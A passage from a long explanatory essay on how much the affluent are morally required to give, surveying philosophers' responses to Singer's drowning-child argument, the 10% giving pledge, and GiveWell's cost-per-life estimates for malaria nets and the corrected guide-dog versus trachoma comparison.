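| 4 | $38,000 | 7.0 | 700 | 1,050 |
| 5 | $32,500 | 8.1 | 810 | 1,220 |
| 6 | $27,000 | 9.6 | 960 | 1,450 |
| 7 | $21,500 | 11.8 | 1,180 | 1,780 |

She must keep giving as long as the weighted cost of the next gift is below 1,000 units, the value of the life it saves. With a weight of 100 she may stop after six gifts, and with a weight of 150 after three. With no extra weight, the seventh gift costs her about 12 units, so she must keep giving.

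The weight is hard to choose. If it is above 200, she may refuse even the first gift, and by the same reasoning she may let a child drown in front of her to save $5,500. If it is 10, she must become very poor. Scheffler's rule shows what form a limit could take, but the number probably has to come from our judgments about the very cases in dispute.

The rule also makes her duty to give depend on some charities saving lives cheaply. If the only charity available prevented one death per $100,000, her $5,500 would do 55 units of good, and with a weight of 100 she could keep it. But once she has decided to give, the extra weight gives her no reason to prefer a worse charity, since $5,500 costs her the same wherever she sends it.

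### Counting the whole sacrifice

The table treats each year separately. A rule that weighs each gift against the accountant's current income would require the same six gifts in her fortieth year as in her first, regardless of the 234 children she may already have saved. Garrett Cullity thinks this is the wrong way to count. He distinguishes an iterative approach, which assesses each sacrifice separately, from one that considers the total a person has given up over a life. On the second approach, the accountant may refuse to give another $5,500, though it is a small sum in itself, because she has already given a million dollars.

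But a child who needs help now needs it just as much however many others the accountant has saved, so Cullity has to explain why her past gifts should count. Murphy and Driver (2007), in *The moral demands of affluence*, set out his argument that the extreme demand undermines itself. We usually have reason to save a life because the person saved can go on to enjoy "partial goods", such as friendships and personal projects, which involve caring more about some people and things than others. If it is wrong for the accountant to pursue these goods while others are in need, Cullity argues, then she has no good reason to help someone else have them. So the extreme demand removes the reason for helping that it depends on.

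Cullity's argument shows that nobody can ask the accountant to save lives for the sake of friendship while treating her own friendships as worthless. But Singer doesn't treat them as worthless. He can say that her friendships matter as much as anyone else's, and that she should give up some of them only when other people would otherwise lose more. We also have reasons to save a child that have nothing to do with friendship, such as the pain and terror of dying. The argument works better against someone who thinks it is simply wrong to enjoy a partial good while others are in need than against someone who thinks such goods can be outweighed.

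### Lisa and the ponds

Timmerman tests the effect of repetition with his own case. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she comes to the bank in person, and the bank won't refund her. On the way there she passes hundreds of small ponds, each with a child drowning in it. Saving a child takes five minutes, and once she goes into the bank the remaining children will die. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

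If Singer's principle is true, Lisa must keep saving children until she has lost her house, her books and everything else that isn't nearly as important as a child's life. She would also never be allowed to rebuild her life, because any money she earned could be used to save more children. Timmerman thinks morality allows her, on at least one day in the next eighty years, to stop the hackers early and go to the theatre. If that is right, the principle is false, because it has no exceptions.

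Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must save a great many of the children, though far fewer than Singer's principle requires. His main complaint is that Singer's pond is "under-described". Readers imagine that the rescue happens once, so agreeing that they must ruin their clothes this time doesn't commit them to doing so every day. Someone can therefore firmly believe in the duty to rescue the child in the pond and still reject the principle that Singer draws from it.

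Some consequentialists will insist that Lisa must never go to the theatre. Timmerman replies that Singer wanted to persuade people who are not consequentialists, using beliefs they already hold. Singer might also say that our reactions to strange cases are unreliable. But that would count just as much against our reaction to the original pond case, which is his main support for the principle.

Lisa's evening out is harder to accept once we picture it in detail. If saving a child costs $200, the price of an expensive ticket could save a life, and she would be watching the play while a child she could have saved drowned across the road. Some readers will conclude that she has to go back to the ponds after all. The accountant's evening out is easier to accept, because at $5,500 a life, a $100 ticket is about a fifty-fifth of the cost of saving a child. If Lisa may go to the theatre once, the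 accountant may surely go now and then. Timmerman suggests that we owe aid agencies whatever we would have to sacrifice in Lisa's place. This test is clear, but people will disagree about the result.

The case also does little to weaken the moderate principle, because one evening at the theatre may well be morally significant for someone who has spent decades pulling children out of ponds.

Theron Pummer's discussion of frequent rescues in *The Rules of Rescue* separates your reason to save someone from your permission to refuse, which Cullity's approach tends to conflate. He thinks the reason to save the next person is just as strong however many people you have already saved, but your permission to refuse grows stronger as the sacrifices you can expect over a lifetime build up. Those sacrifices include the burden of constantly looking out for people to help, as well as money.

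Pummer can therefore explain why the accountant and a colleague on the same salary who has never given anything may have different duties to the same child. The accountant can refuse to help because of what she has sacrificed in thirty years of giving away half her income, but her colleague can't. Pummer doesn't specify exactly when this permission begins, and perhaps no theory could, but he doesn't have to tell Lisa that the last child matters less than the first.

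### When other people give nothing

The accountant could give much less if everyone else gave too. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy (2000) argues that the real problem with Singer's principle is that it makes *unfair* demands on those who comply when others don't. He thinks complaints about excessive demands do little more than affirm the status quo. He sees beneficence as a shared project. Each person must do what they would have to do if everyone did their part, and other people's failures don't add to that.

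Suppose a thousand equally well-off donors could save 2,000 children at $5,500 each. The total cost is $11 million, so each donor's fair share is $11,000, which saves two children. Now suppose that half of the donors give nothing. The other five hundred pay their shares and save a thousand children, leaving a thousand in danger. Under Singer's principle, each of the five hundred must give another $11,000, and more if some of them refuse. Murphy says they have done their duty. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes him as saying, "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," but considers his view flawed.

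Murphy's principle limits how much other people's inaction can add to your duty, but it sets no maximum on how much you may owe. If there were 20,000 children to save, each donor's share would be $110,000 even if everyone gave, and Murphy could not object that this was unfair.

The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) applies Murphy's complaint to the children as well. If donors should not have to suffer because others fail to give, neither should the thousand children, who stand to lose far more.

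According to *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023), Murphy applies his principle even to rescues at a pond. If two adults could each easily save one of two drowning children and one adult walks away, the principle allows the other to save one child and let the second drown. Cullity explains that the rescuer must go back because the second child, like the first, desperately needs help that the rescuer can easily give.

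Finley agrees with Murphy that something unfair has happened, but blames the adult who walked away and left the rescuer to do twice the work. This wrong to the rescuer is separate from the wrong of abandoning the child, and it remains even if the rescuer saves both children. The rescuer must still go back for the second child, but has a complaint against the adult who left.

This works for the five hundred donors too. A non-donor might object that one more gift would not have changed what each of the others had to do. Finley answers with a case in which three equally strong swimmers find six drowning children. Each swimmer can save two easily and three at most. One saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones could say that Smith was never going to help, so the first swimmer would have had to save three even if Jones had joined in. Smith could say the same about Jones. Finley replies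 that Smith and Jones each contributed to the unfair burden, just as each person who votes for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even if no single vote decided it.

Countries have argued over how to share the burden of real rescues. After a ship carrying migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy sent its navy to search for people in danger in the Mediterranean, then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The operation that replaced this one focused mainly on border control, and people continued to drown. Italy had a fair complaint against other governments, but it would be strange to think this allowed an Italian captain to sail past a sinking boat once Italy had rescued its share.

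Finley doesn't say how much people must do to make up for others who fail to do their share. Keith Horton has suggested that the unfairness counts more heavily against the duty as the extra burden grows. On that view, the accountant must do more than her fair share when others do nothing, but may stop sooner than if the same need had arisen without anyone failing to do their share.

### Is the objection itself sound?

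Williams, Scheffler, Cullity and Pummer all limit what a person must do by appealing to something that person would lose. Shelly Kagan thinks this appeal would also justify killing. If the accountant's interests count a hundred times over, she may refuse a gift that would leave her 12 units worse off and let a child die. But the same weighting would let her *kill* a child to gain 12 units, for example by taking $5,500 worth of medicine from a clinic, which nobody who believes in moral options accepts.

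A defender of options can add a separate rule against doing harm. Kagan argues that this rule then needs its own argument, because the size of the sacrifice doesn't supply one. Ordinary morality can also be very demanding when it forbids harm. You may not murder a rich uncle even if the inheritance would transform your life, and someone dying of kidney failure may not steal a kidney. If people accept those demands, they can't object to Singer simply because he asks too much.

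Pummer has an answer, at least for some options. He thinks we may refuse to help partly because we are entitled to decide how our own lives go, and that this entitlement doesn't extend to violating other people's rights. The accountant may therefore keep her own money but may not take the clinic's. This is close to what most people believe, but rights now explain much of what cost was supposed to explain.

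Sobel makes a deeper criticism with the case of Joe and Sally. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent though reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think that a theory that requires Joe to give Sally a kidney is too demanding. Sobel replies that Sally could complain that a theory that lets Joe keep both kidneys is too demanding on *her*. Her loss is much greater than his, so if the problem were really the size of the loss, her complaint would be stronger.

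People ignore Sally's complaint because they already believe that the losses a theory requires someone to bear count for more than the losses it allows someone to suffer. As Sobel points out, consequentialists deny this. The demandingness objection therefore can't refute consequentialism, because it has force only for people who have already rejected consequentialism on other grounds.

Someone might object to the total cost over a lifetime, or say that consequentialism never gives us a day off. Sobel observes that the people who go without help don't get a day off either. A child with malaria would gladly accept the accountant's burden in exchange for their own. Even if the word "demand" applies only to what a theory requires, that doesn't show that the costs it requires matter more.

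Sobel hasn't shown that Joe must give up his kidney, and doesn't claim to. In a later essay, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel stands by the earlier argument and says that a successful objection would have to explain which costs are especially demanding and which are not. Singer infers a principle from our firm judgment that we must save the child in the pond. Defenders of options can likewise infer, from their firm judgment that Joe may refuse, that it matters whether a theory imposes a cost or merely allows it. The accountant can defend her limit in this way, but not merely by saying how much she would lose, because the parents of the next child can say the same with more reason.

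She also might not be required to give much less under a different moral theory. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many people have found it attractive partly because it seems less demanding than utilitarianism while still treating everyone impartially. Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that, in the world as it is, the two theories require about as much help for people in need. For a child who will die without $5,500 has a much stronger reason to reject a principle that lets the accountant keep the money than the accountant has to reject one that makes her give it.

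Ashford also argues that contractualism would stay extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about, whereas a plausible form of utilitarianism would become much less demanding if the world improved. The theories differ in whether they add together different people's interests. Suppose a city could save one life by cancelling a festival that a million people would mildly enjoy. A utilitarian can add up the million small pleasures and may conclude that the festival should go ahead. A contractualist who follows Scanlon compares individual complaints one at a time, and nobody who misses the festival has as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

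## The ten per cent pledge: duty or ideal?

Donors who think the duty to give has a limit still need a figure to work with, and the best known is 10 per cent of income. People who sign Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* promise to give at least that share of their income, for life or until they retire, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". Keeping the promise is a matter of conscience, since it is not legally binding, and signers can resign by filling in a form.

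For the accountant earning $80,000, the pledge comes to $8,000 a year if she counts her income before tax. At $5,500 per life, that saves about three children every two years. Over forty years she would give $320,000 and save 58 lives, about a quarter of the number she would save with six gifts of $5,500 every year.

By August 2026, 11,153 people from 118 countries had signed the pledge, according to Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge*. Twenty-two people had joined a further scheme, in which they give away everything above an allowance they set for themselves. Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025). Early signers promised to fight poverty in developing countries, but around the end of 2014 the organisation widened the pledge to cover help for anyone, which some members feared would dilute it.

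Giving What We Can explains in *Why is the 🔸10% Pledge 10%?* that it chose a tenth because that is a significant share of a person's income but within reach of most people in wealthy countries, and because it recalls the Jewish and Christian practice of tithing. Amy Berg (2023), in *Why Ten Percent?*, quotes an interview in which MacAskill, who helped to found the organisation, calls 10 per cent "a totally arbitrary number" and asks why it shouldn't be 9 or 11. MacAskill defends the figure by arguing that people who promise 1 per cent would probably have given that much anyway, while 10 per cent is achievable and makes a real difference.

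Signers have a duty to give because they promised to. It is harder to say whether they had one before they signed, and whether the rest of us have one now.

### A small sacrifice

One might think that well-off people have a duty to give away a tenth of their income, as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The most promising argument for this is that they would hardly miss the money. In *Giving Isn't Demanding* (2018), William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord argue that giving 10 per cent reduces a well-off person's well-being only a little. According to Berg, one of their reasons is that people tend to overestimate how bad they will feel after a setback and how long the feeling will last.

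The accountant's figures support them. On the same invented scale, where a child's life is worth 1,000 units, she loses about 7 units by giving $8,000 and does about 1,450 units of good. To justify not giving, she would have to weigh her own interests nearly two hundred times as heavily as other people's.

But she can't use this argument to justify stopping at 10 per cent. She would lose about 9 units by giving a second $8,000, which would save as many children as the first. The small sacrifice supports a minimum level of giving, and MacAskill concedes that there is no "privileged stopping point" until people are doing almost everything they can.

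### Saints and heroes

Perhaps giving a tenth is an ideal, like the act of the soldier in J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Moral philosophers had usually sorted acts into those we must do, those we must not do, and those that are morally indifferent. Urmson thought none of these categories fitted the soldier's act, or that of a doctor who volunteers to work in a distant city stricken by plague. The doctor may say that he is only doing his duty, but nobody else could have told him beforehand that he had to go, and we don't blame his colleagues for staying at home.

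Urmson draws the line here for largely practical reasons. Duties are the part of morality that people press on one another, so ordinary people have to be able to meet them. Christian Tarsney's *Rejecting Supererogationism* (2018) summarises the danger of demanding more: people would find the demands so hard to meet that moral requirements in general would lose some of their force, and society would lose more than it gained.

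By this standard, the ten per cent pledge is a poor candidate for heroism. Religious communities have long expected a tenth from ordinary believers, and the accountant can give it without changing her life much. A defender of Urmson could reply that only about eleven thousand people have signed, and that a rule nearly everyone ignores is just what Urmson feared. But people may give little because nobody expects more of them. The argument depends on what they could manage if others did expect it, and the history of tithing suggests that many could manage ten per cent. Urmson's view is a much better defence of Zell Kravinsky keeping his second kidney than of the accountant keeping her $8,000.

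### Being serious about helping

Kant's imperfect duty, with its latitude over when, whom and how much to help, lies between a debt and an ideal. Critics often find it too lax. Liam Murphy, for instance, thinks a few minor kindnesses from time to time would satisfy such a duty.

Robert Noggle thinks an imperfect duty can require much more. In *Give Till It Hurts?* he starts from a fault in theories that cap the total sacrifice a person owes. Suppose Alice has reached the cap and then comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. These theories imply that she may walk on. Cullity tries to avoid this result by suggesting that she save the child and deduct the price of her ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle replies that she may have no next donation to deduct it from, for example if she gave away a large inheritance all at once or has already spent twenty years working for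 Médecins Sans Frontières.

Noggle therefore sets no cap and asks what it means to have an end. If Jane wants to restore her bungalow, she can skip a weekend's work on it. But if she has the time and money and never touches the house, we will stop believing that she wants to restore it. Noggle thinks morality requires people to treat the welfare of others as an "ultimate end", one so central to their lives that they wouldn't sacrifice it for anything less important. Reading the cereal box at breakfast is also an end, but a trivial one, and a person who cared that little about strangers would not be doing their duty.

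People with several ultimate ends have to make room for each of them. Suppose Amy says that restoring her 1967 Mustang matters to her as much as touring Europe. She needn't spend the same amount on both, but if she keeps booking better hotels and never buys a part for the car, we will doubt her, because someone who cared equally about both would stay in hostels and put some of the savings towards the car. Someone who makes helping others an ultimate end will similarly find cheaper ways to pursue their other ends and give away part of what they save. Noggle thinks something like a tithe might be about right for a moderately affluent person. A desperately poor person may owe little or nothing, and a very rich one far more than a tenth.

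Alice is never finished with this duty, so she can't walk past the pond and still claim to care about other people's welfare. Noggle admits that the account sets no exact amount, but thinks this is an advantage. We can usually tell whether a student is serious about philosophy without specifying how many books a serious student must read.

The accountant could probably satisfy Noggle by giving a tenth of her income, even if she then spent $5,500 on a new kitchen. Her commitment would be intact, though the money could have saved another child. Noggle can explain why she must help at the pond but may refuse an appeal in the post, because a child drowning nearby is an emergency and a rare chance to help. Singer and Unger deny that this difference matters so much, and someone who agrees with them will think the freedom Noggle gives donors lets too many children die.

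### Owing strangers nothing

Ryan Davis (2023), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, argues that people owe strangers no help unless they have voluntarily taken on an obligation to give it. He calls this view rights minimalism, and regards effective altruists as moral heroes because they give up something that nobody could demand of them.

Davis doesn't think strangers' lives matter little. Davis's argument uses Joshua Gert's distinction between two ways a reason can be strong. A reason with *justifying* strength can make an act permissible despite the reasons against it, and a reason with *requiring* strength can make it wrong to do anything else. The pleasure of a summer holiday may justify a year of saving and planning without requiring anyone to go. Davis thinks a stranger's need can justify giving up a home or a pension, but has no requiring strength.

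To show how this could be true, Davis borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, Thomson is dying, and only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand on her brow will save her. She has no right to have him fly in from the West Coast. If he is already in the room, it would be indecent of him not to cross it, but Thomson says she still has no right to his touch, because it would be shocking if a right faded as it became harder to respect. Davis thinks moral requirements work like these rights. If an act is wrong, other people could in principle prevent it without violating the agent's rights, but Thomson's friends may not drag Fonda to her bedside.

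On this view, a passer-by who lets the child in the pond drown is indecent but violates no moral requirement. Many people will think this refutes the view, but Davis replies that our intuitions about helping strangers are almost worthless as evidence. Self-interest may lead people to think they owe little, but people also like to seem generous, and they can say they owe a lot without giving anything. Davis would rather accept whatever the best general theory implies. If rights minimalism is false, he thinks the truth is probably very demanding. He distrusts moderate answers, which he thinks philosophers reach by adjusting their theories to fit their intuitions.

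Davis's own argument relies on intuition too, since it works only if we share Thomson's sense of what would be shocking. It also seems to cover less than the pledge does, because rights minimalism is about people's rights over their own bodies, and Davis deliberately makes no claims about property. We can agree that nobody may demand the touch of Fonda's hand and still think people in need have a claim on some of his money. Davis might reply that earning the money took part of Fonda's life, but that would bring back the question of property.

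### Strict about where, lax about how much

Effective altruists disagree about whether their giving is a duty, and ordinary members are more willing than leaders to say that it is. Berg cites a 2015 survey of about 2,300 members, in which 34 per cent saw effective altruism only as an opportunity and 63 per cent saw it as an obligation or as both.

Berg thinks there is an inconsistency behind this disagreement. Effective altruists tell donors to give wherever their money does the most good, but let them stop at a round number like ten per cent. Berg considers six explanations for why they are stricter about where to give than about how much, and finds none of them fully convincing.

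Effective altruists can't say exactly which charity does the most good, and they accept reasonable disagreement about it. So their advice on where to give is also imprecise, though "the most good" may be a natural standard for it in a way that no figure is for how much to give. Many of them are also utilitarians, who do have a natural standard for how much, which is to keep giving until another gift would harm them as much as it would help others.

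A more practical explanation is that asking for more would put people off. Ben Sachs doubts this, citing an experiment in which people who could cheat on a test for small payments did so regularly, but only by a little. If we treat moral demands the same way, people who accept a very high standard will fall slightly short of it and still give far more than a tenth. Berg replies that people who will cheat for ten cents may abandon a costly lifelong commitment altogether. The experiment provides very little evidence about either possibility.

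If effective altruism is only a project, as MacAskill says, nobody has to take it up. Berg compares it with pottery, which someone can take up as a career or do a few times a year. But then there is nothing special about giving 10 per cent. It is also hard to see why Singer should condemn David Geffen's multimillion-dollar gift to Lincoln Center, a performing arts complex in New York, since nobody condemns people for not taking up pottery.

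MacAskill also argues that the movement should concentrate on how to do the most good, because people have neglected that question more than how much we owe. Berg answers that research helps nobody until someone acts on it, and that far more people can give a tenth of their income than can run a randomised trial. The efficiency duty applies only to those who choose to give, so it would also explain why the movement treats the two questions differently. Berg objects that many non-consequentialists find that duty too strict and many consequentialists find it too lax.

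The remaining explanation is that giving very large sums would alienate people from the things they care about. But giving to a cause that means nothing to you can be alienating too. Parents whose child has had cancer might find it easier to give 20 per cent of their income to cancer research than 10 per cent to controlling schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.

Berg concludes that effective altruists should ask people to give more rather than relax their standards about where to give, which would mean abandoning the movement's central idea. Pummer suggests that, as a compromise, some donors with a personal connection to a charity may choose it even if it is half as effective, provided they give twice as much. Berg notes that this quickly becomes impossible, since a donor who owes 10 per cent and prefers a charity a tenth as effective would have to give away their entire income.

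A simpler explanation is that the two demands require different amounts of sacrifice. The accountant loses nothing by moving her $8,000 to a better charity if she has no ties to either, but giving another $8,000 leaves her with less to live on. Someone who believes in moral options can therefore be strict about where she gives and lenient about how much. Berg's cancer example shows that, for some people, moving a gift is a sacrifice too. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against the movement's utilitarians, who think that their own losses count for no more than anyone else's.

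### What counts as having done enough?

The pledge measures what donors give up, but we could instead measure what they achieve. In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, Barry and Lawford-Smith ask which measure determines whether someone has done their duty.

The amount of good someone has already done can't by itself settle whether they have a duty to do more. In one thought experiment, a woman's blood contains a rare antibody, so each time she gives blood she helps save hundreds of lives. Giving blood is almost no sacrifice for her, and she doesn't find it unpleasant. It would be unreasonable for her to refuse to give again on the grounds that she has already saved so many people. James Harrison, an Australian whose blood really did contain such an antibody, had a much better excuse, since he hated pain and the sight of blood.

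Sacrifice alone doesn't show that someone has done their duty either. Suppose a woman gives 15 per cent of her income to save someone when she should have known that the person would be saved anyway. She has sacrificed more than the pledge requires, but she has wasted her money and has not done her duty.

Barry and Lawford-Smith conclude that both matter, as do the donor's intentions and reasonable beliefs. Someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, has done their part even if the charity's computers crash and the money goes missing. A businessman who loses money on an investment that happens to help the poor has not done his part, because he never meant to help anyone.

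Sacrifice is also hard to define. Barry and Lawford-Smith count money, time, effort and physical harm rather than lost happiness. If only lost happiness counted, a rich miser could satisfy the duty with a tiny gift that made him miserable, while a doctor who gave up a well-paid career to work in war zones, and loved the work, would have done nothing towards it. Barry and Lawford-Smith judge how heavy each sacrifice is by what we can reasonably expect it to mean to someone in the giver's position, so 10 per cent would be a different sacrifice for a cleaner and a millionaire.

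Barry and Lawford-Smith's most controversial suggestion is that a wasteful donor may still owe something. They compare three people, one giving to an already rich university, one to an effective campaign for equal pay in Canada, and one to the best malaria charity. They find it "intriguing" that only the last may have satisfied the duty, but they don't defend this. If they are right, the accountant could keep giving $8,000 a year and still fall far short of the duty. At a charity that prevents one death per $100,000, that money would prevent only one death every twelve and a half years. The pledge partly guards against this, because signers must choose charities they sincerely believe are the most effective. Barry and Lawford-Smith would also ask whether that belief was reasonable.

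### Giving without knowing whether you must

Many people who have read all these arguments still won't know whether giving is a duty. Tarsney argues that they should give anyway.

Suppose you can spend $500 on a new television or give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor households. You are sure that giving is either a duty or a good act beyond duty, but not sure which. If it is a duty, buying the television is wrong. If it is beyond duty, buying the television is permissible, but giving is still at least as good a choice when you take everything into account, including your own interests. Decision theorists say that giving *dominates* buying the television because it is better on one view and no worse on the other. Tarsney concludes that buying the television would be irrational even if you think giving is probably optional, though this doesn't show that giving is a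 duty.

Even someone who believes in rights minimalism may have to accept this. Davis allows that helping may be what a person ought to do, all things considered, and denies only that morality requires it. A minimalist who believes they ought to help, but has some doubt about minimalism, has no reason strong enough to justify risking wrongdoing by buying the television.

However, the argument fails if you take seriously the possibility that the two choices can't be ranked. Perhaps a stranger's need and your own enjoyment are too different to compare. Or they may be *on a par*, Ruth Chang's term for comparable things when neither is better and they are not equal.

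MacAskill has shown that if you ignore any theory that can't rank two options and follow the ones that can, your preferences can form a circle. For example, you might also be able to spend the $500 on a holiday, and have some belief in each of three theories. The first ranks the charity above the television, the second ranks the television above the holiday, and the third ranks the holiday above the charity. Each theory is unable to compare the remaining option with the two it ranks. If you ignore the theories that can't rank a given pair, you will prefer the charity to the television, the television to the holiday, and the holiday to the charity.

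Tarsney thinks we don't really regard modest giving and spending as on a par, because we admire someone who gives more than they must in a way we don't admire a prudent colleague who gives the bare minimum. This is a reasonable point about what most of us believe, but it isn't enough for Tarsney's argument. If you think there is even a small chance that the two are on a par, dominance alone no longer requires you to give.

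Another problem concerns people who think it is rational to choose less than the best. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that you may always do what is best for yourself as long as you violate no moral constraint, such as the one against killing. Then you can be at most 40 per cent confident in Tarsney's principle, because the two are contradictory. It seems strange that you must follow a principle you think is probably false. Tarsney answers that some rules of rationality may bind people whether or not they believe them, and that it is implausible anyway that a rational person could ignore the balance of their own reasons.

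The argument also fails if we have even the slightest suspicion that buying the television would be the better choice. Tarsney admits that we are rarely certain enough for dominance to apply strictly. We would then have to weigh how likely each theory is against how much is at stake if it is true, and there is no agreed way to do that. A small chance of letting someone die may still outweigh a smaller chance of wrongly going without a television, but showing this would take a different and more ambitious argument.

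Tarsney argues that people must give only until they start to doubt that giving more would be for the best. They need not become as poor as those they help, because a parent who moves the family into a hovel to pay for more deworming pills may well be making a mistake, and dominance then no longer applies. He thinks people may disagree about whether a family should live on $50,000 instead of $60,000 to save the equivalent of three lives a year, but that nobody would think it a mistake for the family to give $1,000. The accountant also takes home $60,000, so by this reasoning she should give at least $1,000. She should give $8,000 only if she is sure that giving the other $7,000 would not be a mistake.

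## Guide dogs, eye surgery and malaria nets: how far charities differ

How wrong it could be to choose the worse of two charities depends partly on how much worse it is. A comparison involving blindness persuaded many people that the gap is enormous. Training one guide dog in the United States, and teaching a blind person to work with it, costs about $40,000. The same money could supposedly cure some 2,000 people in Africa of trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Peter Singer used this comparison in a 2013 TED talk, and for several years effective altruists often introduced their ideas with it.

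Singer got the figures from Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013). Ord took the cost of the dog from American guide dog schools, which estimated $38,000 to $50,000. For the operation, he used *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large 2006 survey of health programmes, which lists a cost of $7.14 per operation and a cure rate of 77 per cent. Operating on both eyes at that rate costs about $18.50 per patient cured, so $40,000 would cure more than 2,000 people. A donor who chose the dog would waste about 99.95 per cent of the good the money could do.

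Private donors face this choice, but Ord concedes that health officials rarely do, because they usually have to spend their budgets on people in one country or group of countries. Giving What We Can had a similar comparison on its website by 2011, according to Jeff Kaufman's *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (jefftk, 2023).

### Correcting the figure

Trachoma blinds people slowly. The infection scars the eyelids until the lashes turn inwards and scrape the eye at every blink, which is intensely painful and eventually damages the cornea. Surgeons can turn the lashes away from the eye, but they can't usually restore sight already lost. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Singer was therefore wrong to talk about curing blindness, since the operation only prevents it.

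It also takes more than one operation to prevent one case, since some patients would never have gone completely blind. The post cites a rough GiveWell calculation in which surgeons prevent one case of full blindness for every 6 to 20 successful operations, at $20 to $60 each. Preventing a case would then cost between $120 and $1,200, and $40,000 would prevent between 33 and 330 cases. Ord apparently read the 77 per cent as the share of patients saved from blindness, when it was the share whose eyelids the surgeons successfully repaired.

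A doctor specialising in infectious diseases, who disclosed that she is married to Ord, thought the correction went too far. People whose lashes have already turned inwards often go blind, and she guessed that the number of operations per case of blindness prevented was closer to two than to ten. She was comfortable with a figure of about $100 per case, or 400 cases for the price of a guide dog. The post's author thanked her and admitted doing too little fact-checking before criticising other people's.

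Singer admitted his slip about curing blindness, but said the point would be just as strong if the number were 400, or even 40. He is right that preventing 40 cases of blindness matters far more than providing one guide dog. The comparison understates the value of the surgery in one way, because keeping your sight is much better than having a guide dog, and the operation also ends the pain. But a fortyfold gap is far smaller than a two-thousandfold one, and donors with other reasons for choosing the dog may weigh the smaller gap differently.

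A more practical problem is that a donor persuaded by the comparison had nowhere to send the money. Kaufman notes that GiveWell and others had looked into eye surgery without finding high-quality evaluations of it. In 2017 GiveWell estimated very roughly that reversing a severe visual impairment with cataract surgery cost $1,000, but it paused that project in January 2018. GiveWell does recommend a charity that gives children vitamin A, which prevents some blindness. Kaufman calculates that this costs about $3,000 per case prevented, because only about one in 1,100 of the children would otherwise go blind. At that price, $40,000 prevents about 13 cases, although GiveWell recommends the charity mainly because the supplements prevent deaths.

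Some people also dislike the example because they hear it as saying that helping blind people live well is worth less than preventing blindness. Singer replied that if blindness were no disadvantage, there would be no reason to provide guide dogs either. His reply answers the logical point but not another complaint on the Forum, that the example asks a disadvantaged minority to give something up, whereas the rescuer at the pond ruins only their own clothes.

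Effective altruists have mostly switched to other comparisons. In the Forum discussion, Ben Todd, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggested comparing malaria nets with government spending in rich countries. GiveWell estimated at the time that preventing a death with nets cost $7,500, while rich governments will often spend more than $1 million to save one of their citizens, over 130 times as much. Another commenter objected that helping people in rich countries may have larger indirect effects, because they contribute more to economic growth and new technology. Todd conceded that this might reduce a hundredfold gap to about thirtyfold, but called that a guess.

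### Working out the cost of saving a life

Delivering a malaria net costs about $6, but GiveWell thinks saving a life with nets costs thousands of dollars, because most people who sleep under a net would not have died without it. GiveWell has to estimate how many would have.

The first step is to find the cost of protecting one young child, since young children are the most likely to die of malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) calculates this for Uganda, where a net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver, so a hundred nets cost $425. Families use about 63 of them, with 1.8 people under each, which protects about 113 people. About 17 per cent of these, or 19, are children under five, so the cost is about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net.

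The table continues the calculation for Nigeria, following $1 million through each step. The figures come from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant made in December 2024. GiveWell thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the true value lies within the range in the last column.

| Step | Best estimate | Result for $1 million | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a child under five | $20.20 | 49,500 children reached | $15–$25 |
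| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 more children under nets | 14–30% |
| Years of effective protection | 1.2 | 46,000 child-years of protection | 0.8–1.5 |
| Yearly risk of a death related to malaria | 0.68% | 314 deaths expected without nets | 0.34–1.02% |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 55% | About 170 deaths prevented | 44–66% |

Dividing $1 million by 170 gives about $5,900 for each young child's death prevented.

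The last row is based on randomised trials. Researchers combined 23 studies that compared people given treated nets with people who had untreated nets or none, and found that treated nets cut malaria cases by 45 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of people in the trials used their nets, so the benefit to those who do must be larger. But mosquitoes in many places have since become resistant to the insecticide used in the trials. GiveWell thinks this makes nets 5 to 30 per cent less effective, depending on the place and the type of net, since manufacturers now add other chemicals to overcome resistance.

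Nets also wear out. Most countries hand out new ones every three years, but by then many have torn, lost their insecticide or gone missing. GiveWell estimates that, over the whole period, a net in Nigeria gives as much protection as a net like those in the trials would give in 1.2 years.

Finally, GiveWell considers what would have happened without its money. The table already accounts for children who would have got a net elsewhere, such as at a clinic. GiveWell takes off another 15 per cent in Nigeria because its grant may lead other funders to spend less on nets. It then adds benefits missing from the table, such as deaths prevented among older people and the higher incomes that children may earn later if they avoid malaria. After these and some smaller adjustments, its final estimate for Nigeria is about $4,300 per life saved.

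An evaluator can easily make a programme look more cost-effective than it is by leaving out some contributors' costs. For one net grant, GiveWell estimated that the programme would prevent the deaths of 6,600 young children. GiveWell was paying $17.5 million of the $34.7 million total cost. Dividing the total by the number of deaths gives about $5,200 per death prevented. Counting only GiveWell's share would have made the programme look about twice as cost-effective.

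### The latest figures

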